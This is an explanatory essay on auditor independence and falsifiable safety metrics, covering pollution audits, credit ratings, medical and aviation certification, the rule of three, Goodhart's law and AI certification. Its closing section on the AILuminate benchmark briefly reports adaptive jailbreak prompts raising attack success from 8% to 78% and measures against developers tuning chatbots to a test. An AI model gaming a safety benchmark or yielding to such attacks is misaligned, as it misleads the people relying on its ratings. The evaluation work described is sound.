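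The EU allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with those of other states. This makes it hard for laboratories to choose a lenient accreditor, but it doesn't stop clients from choosing a lenient laboratory. Accreditation is also better evidence that a laboratory can measure correctly than that it has no reason to misreport its results.

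### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, began requiring yearly audits of factories with high pollution potential. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certification.

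But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

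Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

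Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had back-checks done at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported airborne particles within the limit at 93% of these plants, and in a narrow band just below it at 73%. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. The auditors seem to have been writing down numbers that would not attract attention.

For all pollutants together, the regression results imply these shares of readings within the limit.

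| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The effect of the new rules is the difference between the gaps:

$$5.4 - 28.8 = -23.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

That is a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance. The back-checked plants under the old rules were not a fully random sample, because the researchers prioritised plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules. This let them compare the same audit firm under both systems. In the full set of audit reports, a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

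### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, with a standard error of 0.10. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

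The result on pollution is less secure than the one on false reports, because it depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping, since those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also high. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but Duflo and colleagues report it in standard deviations.

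The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity and water for more than 70% of readings over ten times the limit, but for fewer than 10% of those less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

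Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. The benefit estimate relies on damage figures that may not apply to Gujarat.

### What the design can and cannot credit

The experiment gives strong evidence for the package as a whole. It can't show how much random assignment, central payment, higher fees, back-checks or bonuses each contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them (the bonuses only in the second year). Citing it as proof that auditors need central funding overstates the result.

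The evidence on two of the parts, the bonuses and the back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as the bonuses began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the bonuses helped. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules if they had recently had a back-check at one, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there too.

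Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business, which works against the back-checks. Random assignment alone does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but testing it would have needed a much larger sample.

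Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random since March 2015, and plants again pay for their audits, at a fixed cost. Its press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, adds that the new guidelines require checks on auditors' accuracy. India has since adopted national rules, in force from 29 August 2025 according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they also provide for random assignment. The trial lasted only two years, so it can't show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

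### When borrowers began paying for ratings

A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay the rating agencies through subscriptions. In 1970, Moody's began charging issuers (the companies and governments that sell the bonds) instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but Moody's was paid by issuers and S&P by investors.

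*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy should have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain why the gap closed. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

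S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers wasn't random, and S&P could have changed its methods around the same time. But the ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which is what a conflict of interest would produce. The comparison doesn't show which agency was right, because S&P might have been too harsh while investors were paying.

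Defaults are a better test of a credit rating's accuracy. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with their rating agency longer had better ratings than similar companies but defaulted just as often. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

Having the users pay doesn't always help either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so an investor seeking high returns may want a generous rating on a risky bond. A car buyer has no such reason to want an inflated crash rating.

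### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold securities backed by the repayments. A triple-A rating, the highest grade, let pension funds and other cautious investors buy them. A bank could show a planned security to several rating agencies and use the ones that gave the best ratings. A few banks arranged most of the deals, so an agency would lose far more business if one of them left than if an ordinary company did.

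The banks also knew roughly how the agencies' models worked and could design a security that just qualified for triple-A. The models underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices and of many loans failing at once. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis.

Bad models might explain this without any conflict of interest, since many investors made the same mistake about house prices. But evidence from inside one agency suggests that incentives mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of collateralised debt obligations, complex securities that were often backed by mortgages. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team that handled new business, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted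 later downgrades. Moody's employees also testified that, after the company went public, managers pressed them harder to win revenue and market share.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends payment by issuers. It points out that even among the mortgage securities of 2008 and 2009, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. This supports the ranking, but a ranking can be correct while every grade is too generous, and a pension fund that buys only triple-A bonds relies on their absolute risk being tiny. Payment by issuers also lets everyone see the rating for free. If investors pay, those who don't subscribe can copy the rating from those who do.

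### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, reviewed the implant's design documents and the company's quality system. PIP could not have sold the implants in Europe without TÜV Rheinland's certificate.

Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit beforehand. PIP's staff could therefore hide the industrial silicone and the records of it before the auditors came. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. The fraud ended in March 2010, when French inspectors found the silicone after surgeons had reported unusually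 many ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. A French court later sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that its legal duty was to check documents, not implants. The EU's Court of Justice partly agreed in 2017. It ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

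PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, but the audits could have failed without bribery or leniency, because PIP's staff could anticipate tests, much as Volkswagen's software could detect them. The payment arrangement still mattered, because a notified body would have risked losing clients if it did costly extra checks that its competitors didn't. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices reduced that problem by requiring surprise audits of every such maker at least once every five years, with tests of sample products.

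### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft as safe. It delegates much of its certification work to aircraft makers because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner itself, and the maker's engineers know the design best. Boeing employees called authorised representatives checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. American airlines had built an excellent safety record under this system.

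Majority staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated the crashes for 18 months. In 2016, according to Business Jet Traveler's report on their findings, an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Boeing also withheld test data from the FAA. A test pilot had rated one MCAS failure as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds.

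Besides problems with delegation, the House staff found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020). More FAA staff would not have helped in those cases, because the experts had already given the right warning.

The aircraft also complied with the rules. According to Good Morning America, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the problem was that "it was compliant and not safe". Even a completely independent inspector could therefore have approved it by checking only compliance. The investigators were Democratic staff and had a reform to promote, but their claims about withheld data and overruled experts are specific, and others can check them against the documents. In December 2020, Congress passed a reform that, among other things, gave the FAA a say over which employees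 a maker may appoint as its representatives and made it illegal for managers to pressure them.

PIP's auditors were outsiders who saw too little, while Boeing's representatives could see almost everything but depended on the company for their careers. Independence and good access are difficult to combine because the people with the best access usually work for the maker.

### Industry money that works

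The insurers that fund IIHS pay claims when people are hurt, so they gain from accurate ratings that lead buyers to safer cars. Carmakers aren't IIHS's clients, so they can't take their business elsewhere if they dislike a rating. When IIHS tested the passenger side of cars it had rated good, it published results that embarrassed both the makers and itself. A rater that depended on fees from those makers would have found it harder to publish them.

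The insurers' interests don't perfectly match the public's, because insurers gain from a safety feature that prevents claims even if it makes cars too expensive for some buyers.

Makers choose and pay UL, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors, but UL has less reason to be lenient. It has thousands of clients, so losing one does little damage, whereas its mark would lose much of its value if certified products began causing fires. Its tests follow published standards, and another laboratory can repeat them. Its inspectors visit factories unannounced to check that products still match the sample it tested. Makers have a reason to accept these checks because shops, electrical inspectors and insurers want certified products.

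These incentives are plausible, but nobody has tested them with a trial like the one in Gujarat. Other laboratories in the United States now certify products to the same standards as UL, which gives manufacturers more choice, and the company that does UL's testing has been publicly traded since 2024. Moody's history is a reason to watch the effects of that listing, although a faulty kettle is much easier to detect than an overrated mortgage security.

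Client-paid testing therefore seems safest where someone else can cheaply repeat the test and errors quickly become visible. Gujarat's auditors measured things that were easy to check, but hardly anyone checked them before the experiment. Investors could not simply remeasure the risk of a mortgage security, and the errors became visible only when house prices fell.

### When a public body should test

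In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues looked for a pattern in nine existing inspection systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

They rated each industry on "criticality", which combines how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to verify a maker's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies did more of the work where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. They were heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private parties did most of the work for radio devices and company accounts, where the potential harm was lower and there was far more to inspect.

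From this they derive a three-step procedure for deciding who should test. A government first asks how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. Next, the government asks who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that best fits both answers. An auditor chosen by the company may be good enough if there are many audits, the risks are well understood and the audit procedure is standardised.

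For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that involve critical risks, sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could audit company governance and security, and run standard tests that need only a model's answers.

They also compare staffing. The table shows how many people work on audits at four of the US public bodies, then that number scaled to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue.

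| Area | Audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. Their scaling is very rough, as they acknowledge. It goes from 40 nuclear specialists to as many as 2,000, and revenue is a poor guide to how much testing an industry needs. The comparison is more useful for judging what skills auditors need, since technical specialists make up 70–90% of the audit staff for both aviation and medical devices.

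The study describes who does the testing now but doesn't measure whether it works. Stein and colleagues assume that a system is effective when the type of auditor suits the industry's conditions, so a common arrangement that works badly could still shape their advice. Aviation is one of their main examples of strong public involvement, yet Boeing's employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. A government that copied the FAA's formal powers without looking at who does the daily work could also end up leaving much of the checking to the companies it regulates.

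Their category of publicly appointed auditors includes arrangements much like Gujarat's new system, in which private firms did the audits but the plants could not choose them. This arrangement suits industries that need too many audits for a public body to do alone. It is easiest to run where back-checks are simple, as with retesting a sample of factory wastewater. Repeating the safety analysis of an airliner's flight controls would take far longer and need engineers who may be hard to find outside the company that designed the controls.

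## What makes a safety metric falsifiable

A back-check works only if the first auditor reported something a second auditor could find to be wrong. A pollution reading qualifies, but a statement that the plant is well run doesn't. The philosopher Karl Popper drew a similar distinction between scientific theories and other theories. He thought a scientific theory rules out certain events, so people can look for those events and reject the theory if they find them.

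### Claims that rule something out

Popper liked to contrast Einstein with Freud. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the sun would bend the light of distant stars, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during the eclipse of 1919 could have contradicted it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save a child. A psychoanalyst could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, so neither man's behaviour could count against psychoanalysis.

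The claim "this product is safe" is hard to falsify. If a kettle gives someone a shock, the maker can reply that the owner overfilled it, that the kettle was old, or that "safe" never meant perfectly safe. A falsifiable claim would be that fewer than 1 in 10,000 boils will cause an electrical fault in kettles that are less than five years old and filled below the maximum line. This claim includes a failure rate, a unit of use and a set of conditions, so an independent tester with enough kettles could show that the maker is wrong.

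Even this claim isn't strictly refutable, because a kettle that meets the limit can still have many faults by chance. Mayo (2018), in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)*, explains that Popper addressed this problem with a methodological rule that scientists treat a probability claim as false once they can reproduce a departure from it. For the kettle, a tester might decide beforehand to run 30,000 boils and reject the claim after seven or more faults. A kettle exactly at the limit would average three faults and would have seven or more only about 3% of the time.

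The tester also has to ask how easily a bad kettle could pass. A kettle that fails once in 100 boils, a hundred times the promised rate, has a 37% chance of getting through 100 boils without a fault. Mayo argues that a pass is good evidence only if the product would probably have failed had the claim been false, and 100 clean boils don't meet that standard.

A failed prediction may not show what went wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper approved of the proposal because it made a new prediction. He objected only to excuses that predict nothing. Volkswagen's claim that a recall would fix its diesel cars' excess emissions was acceptable by this standard, because regulators could test the repaired cars.

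### Eight criteria

A metric is a way of measuring, so it can't itself be true or false. But people can test the prediction they attach to it, for example that drivers of five-star cars die less often than drivers of two-star cars in similar crashes. Six of the criteria below help make such a prediction falsifiable, and the other two make the metric worth using.

| Criterion | What happens without it | Needed for |
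|---|---|---|
| A defined construct | Nobody can say what counts as a failure | Falsifiability |
| A prediction and threshold fixed beforehand | The maker can move the limit after seeing the results | Falsifiability |
| Stated conditions of use | The maker can blame any failure on unusual use | Falsifiability |
| Known measurement error | The maker can blame any bad result on the instruments | Falsifiability |
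| Access for replication | Only the maker can find a counterexample | Falsifiability |
| A rule for withdrawing the metric | The rating body can keep using a metric that has failed | Falsifiability in practice |
| A demonstrated link to harm | A better score may not protect anyone | Usefulness |
| Resistance to optimisation | Scores improve while the product stays the same | Usefulness |

A construct is the quality a test is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argue that testers have to investigate construct validity whenever no single outcome is accepted as an adequate definition of that quality. An employer who uses a block-moving test to predict factory output can compare the scores with output. But suppose a questionnaire predicts how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, and its designer says it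 measures proneness to anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, so the designer needs further evidence, such as whether high scorers also seem tense to their friends and whether scores are unrelated to students' career plans.

Car raters are closer to the employer's position because they can compare ratings with deaths. Someone who claims to measure a company's "safety culture" has no such outcome to compare with. A clear definition of failure is enough to make a metric falsifiable, but showing that it measures what its name claims requires the fuller investigation that Cronbach and Meehl describe.

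Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), adds that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The IIHS small-overlap rating was sound when read as a measure of protection for drivers, but not for the passengers beside them. Messick would call the second reading construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test is too narrow for the conclusion. His other main source of error is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something besides the quality of interest affects the score, as half-worn tyres affected carbon dioxide results in the old European emissions test.

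Popper wanted scientists to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, for much the same reason that medical researchers register a primary outcome. He also wanted other people to be able to check those observations. Someone still has to decide when they have been checked enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which follows set rules and which a court can later overturn. A rating body needs a similar procedure for its metrics, preferably one in which people who didn't design the metrics make the decision.

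A safety metric doesn't have to be linked to harm to be falsifiable, since people can test a prediction before they know whether it is true. The belief that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives was falsifiable long before CAST tested it.

### When nothing has gone wrong

The worst harms are usually rare, so a tester may see none at all. If each use has a probability p of failure, the chance of n independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

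$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a product goes n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show at that confidence level that a product fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the tester needs about 46,000. If one failure occurs, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester has to continue to about 47,000 uses.

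*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the first discussion of the rule of three in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that drug regulators use it. If 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none has liver failure, the true risk could still be 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among the first million patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns researchers to check how thoroughly and for how long a trial looked for harm before they rely on a count of zero. If the trial's doctors would have noticed only half of the cases, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

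*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

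When Kalra and Paddock published their study, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, their true death rate could still have been as high as 230 per 100 million miles, about 200 times the human rate. Self-driving fleets have driven much further since, but the distance required to show that they are as safe as human drivers hasn't changed.

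Even a safe fleet would also probably fail a test that allowed no deaths. Self-driving cars twice as safe as human drivers would still cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate of a fleet as safe as human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, in which the fleet would cause about 96 deaths. A fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive that far.

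Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human rate. But using injuries as a surrogate for deaths requires evidence that cars which injure fewer people also kill fewer. A self-driving car might avoid most minor collisions and still make an occasional mistake at high speed.

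### Independence and representative sampling

The rule of three assumes that every trial is independent, so that one result gives no information about the next. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* shows how to allow for trials that aren't. Researchers pooled three trials of a coating that protects young children's teeth and found no harm from it. But many children had the coating several times, and a child who tolerates it once will probably tolerate it again. A standard correction replaces the number of trials with a smaller effective number:

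$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of applications per child and ρ is the correlation between results in the same child. Suppose 1,000 children have four applications each. If ρ is 0, the applications count as 4,000 independent results and the upper bound is about 1 in 1,300. If ρ is 1, they count as only 1,000 and the bound is about 1 in 330. A record with no adverse events can't show how much independent evidence it contains, because there is nothing to correlate and so no way to estimate ρ from it. The researchers instead calculated bounds for ρ values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

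Software makes this worse because a hundred cars with the same program tend to make the same mistake at the same junction, so the hundredth car to drive through it safely adds little evidence. An update also changes the product, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose a car's braking system fails in 5% of emergencies in heavy snow, and 1% of all emergencies happen in heavy snow. Snow alone then produces 5 failures per 10,000 emergencies. A tester who works only in dry weather could run 30,000 trials without a failure and wrongly conclude that the system fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies. More trials reduce the error from chance, but not the error from leaving out a condition. To avoid this second error, the tester can draw cases at random from a record of actual use, but a new product has no such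 record.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that making a measure a target can make it less reliable. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point in 1975 about British monetary policy. A target can distort a measure in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Luck is the simplest way to get a better score without making a product safer. In NHTSA's Citation crashes, the best head score for the driver was 190 points better than the average, so a manufacturer who could crash twelve cars and submit the best result would have gained that much without changing the car. Mayo quotes a Dutch committee, set up after the psychologist Diederik Stapel fabricated data, that condemned researchers for doing the same thing by repeating an experiment until it works. The remedy is to retest whatever scored best and use only the new result.

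A measure can also stop tracking harm once products move beyond the range in which researchers checked it. Kahane found that cars with excellent crash scores were not measurably safer than those with average scores, so an engineer who raises an average score to an excellent one may barely improve safety. This can happen without cheating, and retesting the car won't reveal it because the excellent score is real. Researchers have to keep comparing scores with deaths and injuries as products improve.

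In deliberate gaming, the maker changes the product or its behavior to raise the score. Volkswagen did this illegally with software, but carmakers that reinforced only the driver's side of a car broke no rule. Messick describes a similar problem in schools, where a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test gets too high a score.

### Varied, random and hidden tests

Testers can make a test harder to game by making it less predictable, but each way of doing so makes the results harder for outsiders to interpret or check.

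Testers can change the test every few years, as Euro NCAP does, but makers still know the current version, and results from different years become harder to compare. Testers can also publish the full range of possible tests and draw a few at random on the day. A maker then has to prepare for the whole range, and outsiders can check that the draw was fair. But one car may get an easier draw than another, so a fair comparison needs several draws for each car. In Europe's road emissions test, traffic provides some of this random variation, which also makes the results less repeatable.

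A hidden test is the hardest to prepare for, but a maker who fails it can't tell whether it was fair, and independent researchers can't repeat it. It would also be a poor legal minimum, because makers need to know what the law requires. Makers also learn something about the test from each result, and one who can submit many versions of a product will eventually learn much of it. Testers can reduce these problems by allowing few attempts, letting an independent body inspect the test, and publishing tests after retiring them.

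Drawing tests at random from a published range seems the best default. Outsiders can replicate these tests and, if the range matches real use, the draws also provide the representative sample that the rule of three requires. Hidden tests are more useful as an occasional check on products that have already passed the published tests.

### A statistical certificate for AI systems

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems much as the kettle example suggests. It notes that the EU's AI Act and other major frameworks require developers to manage risk but don't specify an acceptable failure rate. It also cites a finding that small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time, so passing one fixed set of questions is weak evidence that a model is safe.

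In the first stage of Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate, δ, and a range of conditions, ε, such as how much glare or dirt a camera must tolerate. They compare this to setting a speed limit, since society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. In the second stage, the developer calculates an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ. Anyone with access to the system can test it again under the same δ and ε, and the result will either support the certificate or refute it.

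The second stage uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many slightly altered copies. It runs each copy through the system and records the system's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or do so after a mathematical adjustment, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for error. Neither method needs access to the system's internal workings.

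RoMA fits a curve to its samples so that it can estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in them, but the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no data. Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system with a limit borrowed from aviation, one failure in a billion. On a normal curve, that is about six standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of a few thousand samples is usually less than four standard deviations away. If the true standard deviation were 10% larger than the estimate, the failure rate would be about 25 times higher, or 1 in 40 million.

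Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations for small aviation networks. For language models given input with typing errors, the scores often didn't follow a normal distribution, but RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. An error of that size is small for a system that fails 5% of the time, but it is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit.

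The margin for error raises a separate problem. gRoMA calculates it with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of photographs needed as

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

where t is the margin and α the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. To certify one failure in a billion, t can't exceed 10⁻⁹. With 99% confidence, n is then about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73,000 years at a million photographs a second. The zero-failure bound needs only 4.6 billion clean trials, or 77 minutes at the same speed, because it makes use of the fact that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but they don't work out the number for their own example. They also give no sample size or measured failure rate for the braking system, which they describe as a proof of concept.

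The units don't match either. The aviation limit is per hour of operation, while gRoMA estimates failures per altered photograph. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so one failure in a billion pictures could mean one in about 9,000 hours. One misread picture doesn't necessarily cause a crash, since the system may read the next one correctly, but the certificate can't support a claim about accidents until someone converts one rate to the other.

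Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, and the certificate doesn't cover conditions outside ε or deliberate attempts to make the system fail. A badly chosen ε would produce a valid certificate for the wrong conditions. The aircraft software standard on which they model their certification has the same limitation. They cite a 2011 source for the claim that certified software had caused no crashes, but in the 737 MAX crashes MCAS worked as specified, and the specification was dangerous.

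When scores don't fit a normal curve, they suggest narrowing or redefining ε until the scores do fit, and listing the conditions left uncertified. This is harder to accept, because a developer could then choose the conditions after seeing the results, much like a researcher who switches a trial's primary outcome. To prevent this, the authority would have to fix the new ε and require a fresh sample.

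The first stage doesn't depend on any of these methods. An authority could set a limit of one failure in 10,000 cases for a narrow system already in limited use, draw 30,000 cases at random from its records, and have an independent laboratory count the failures. This test doesn't assume a bell curve, and anyone with access to the records and the system could repeat it. It would not work for a limit of one failure in a billion, because no laboratory could check billions of real cases.

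## How current AI safety tests and ratings compare

Most published safety scores for AI systems come from benchmarks, not random samples of real use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule. Its designers choose the cases, as car safety raters choose the speed and barrier for a crash test.

### AILuminate

AILuminate is probably the closest thing chatbots have to a standard crash test. The non-profits MLCommons and the AI Verify Foundation developed it together. Version 1.0 tests whether a chatbot resists prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, breaches of privacy, and risky advice on health or law.

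MLCommons randomly divided 24,000 prompts into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can use the practice set, a tenth of which is public, to learn what kinds of prompts to prepare for. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that nobody can train a chatbot on it. It also holds further prompts in reserve to check for signs that a developer has tuned its system to the test.

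The benchmark's prompts imitate two kinds of user. One asks outright for something harmful, and the other knows a little about AI safety and might claim to be a researcher. Neither resembles an expert who keeps adjusting an attack until it works. When the testing company PRISM Eval adjusted its prompts in a preliminary study, their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Every official prompt is also a single message, so the benchmark misses harm that builds up over a long conversation.

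People would take too long to read every answer, so MLCommons combines the results of several language models to classify whether each answer breaks the rules. It trained some of these models on answers that three human raters had labelled by majority vote. It keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their results, because a developer could otherwise build the same models into its chatbot and block any answer they would classify as breaking the rules.

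### From unsafe answers to a grade

The score S is the percentage of answers that the judges consider unsafe. For most grades, MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

$$R = \frac{S_{chatbot}}{S_{reference}}$$

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models among those that are small (under 15 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) and relatively open for anyone to download. It uses the worse of their two scores as the reference.

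| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | R of 0.5 or less |
| Good | R between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | R from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | R of 3 or more |

If the reference score is 2% and a chatbot scores 1.4%, R is 0.7 and the chatbot is rated Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.8%, R rises to 1.75 and the same chatbot is rated only Fair. The standard can therefore tighten without a committee agreeing on a new threshold, but a buyer can't tell from a Good rating how often the chatbot gives unsafe answers. NHTSA's stars avoid this problem because they compare cars with a fixed baseline.

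Ghosh and colleagues think the judges are the largest source of error. They tuned the judges to miss few unsafe answers, which means many safe ones are wrongly flagged. They argue that this has much less effect on the grades because the same bias affects the reference models' scores. That is only partly right, because false alarms add about the same amount to both scores and so make the two systems look more alike than they are. Suppose the judges catch 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. A chatbot that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time, against 2% for the reference, should be graded Very Good. The judges would record about 2.9% and 3.9%, so R would be 0.76 and the grade only Good.

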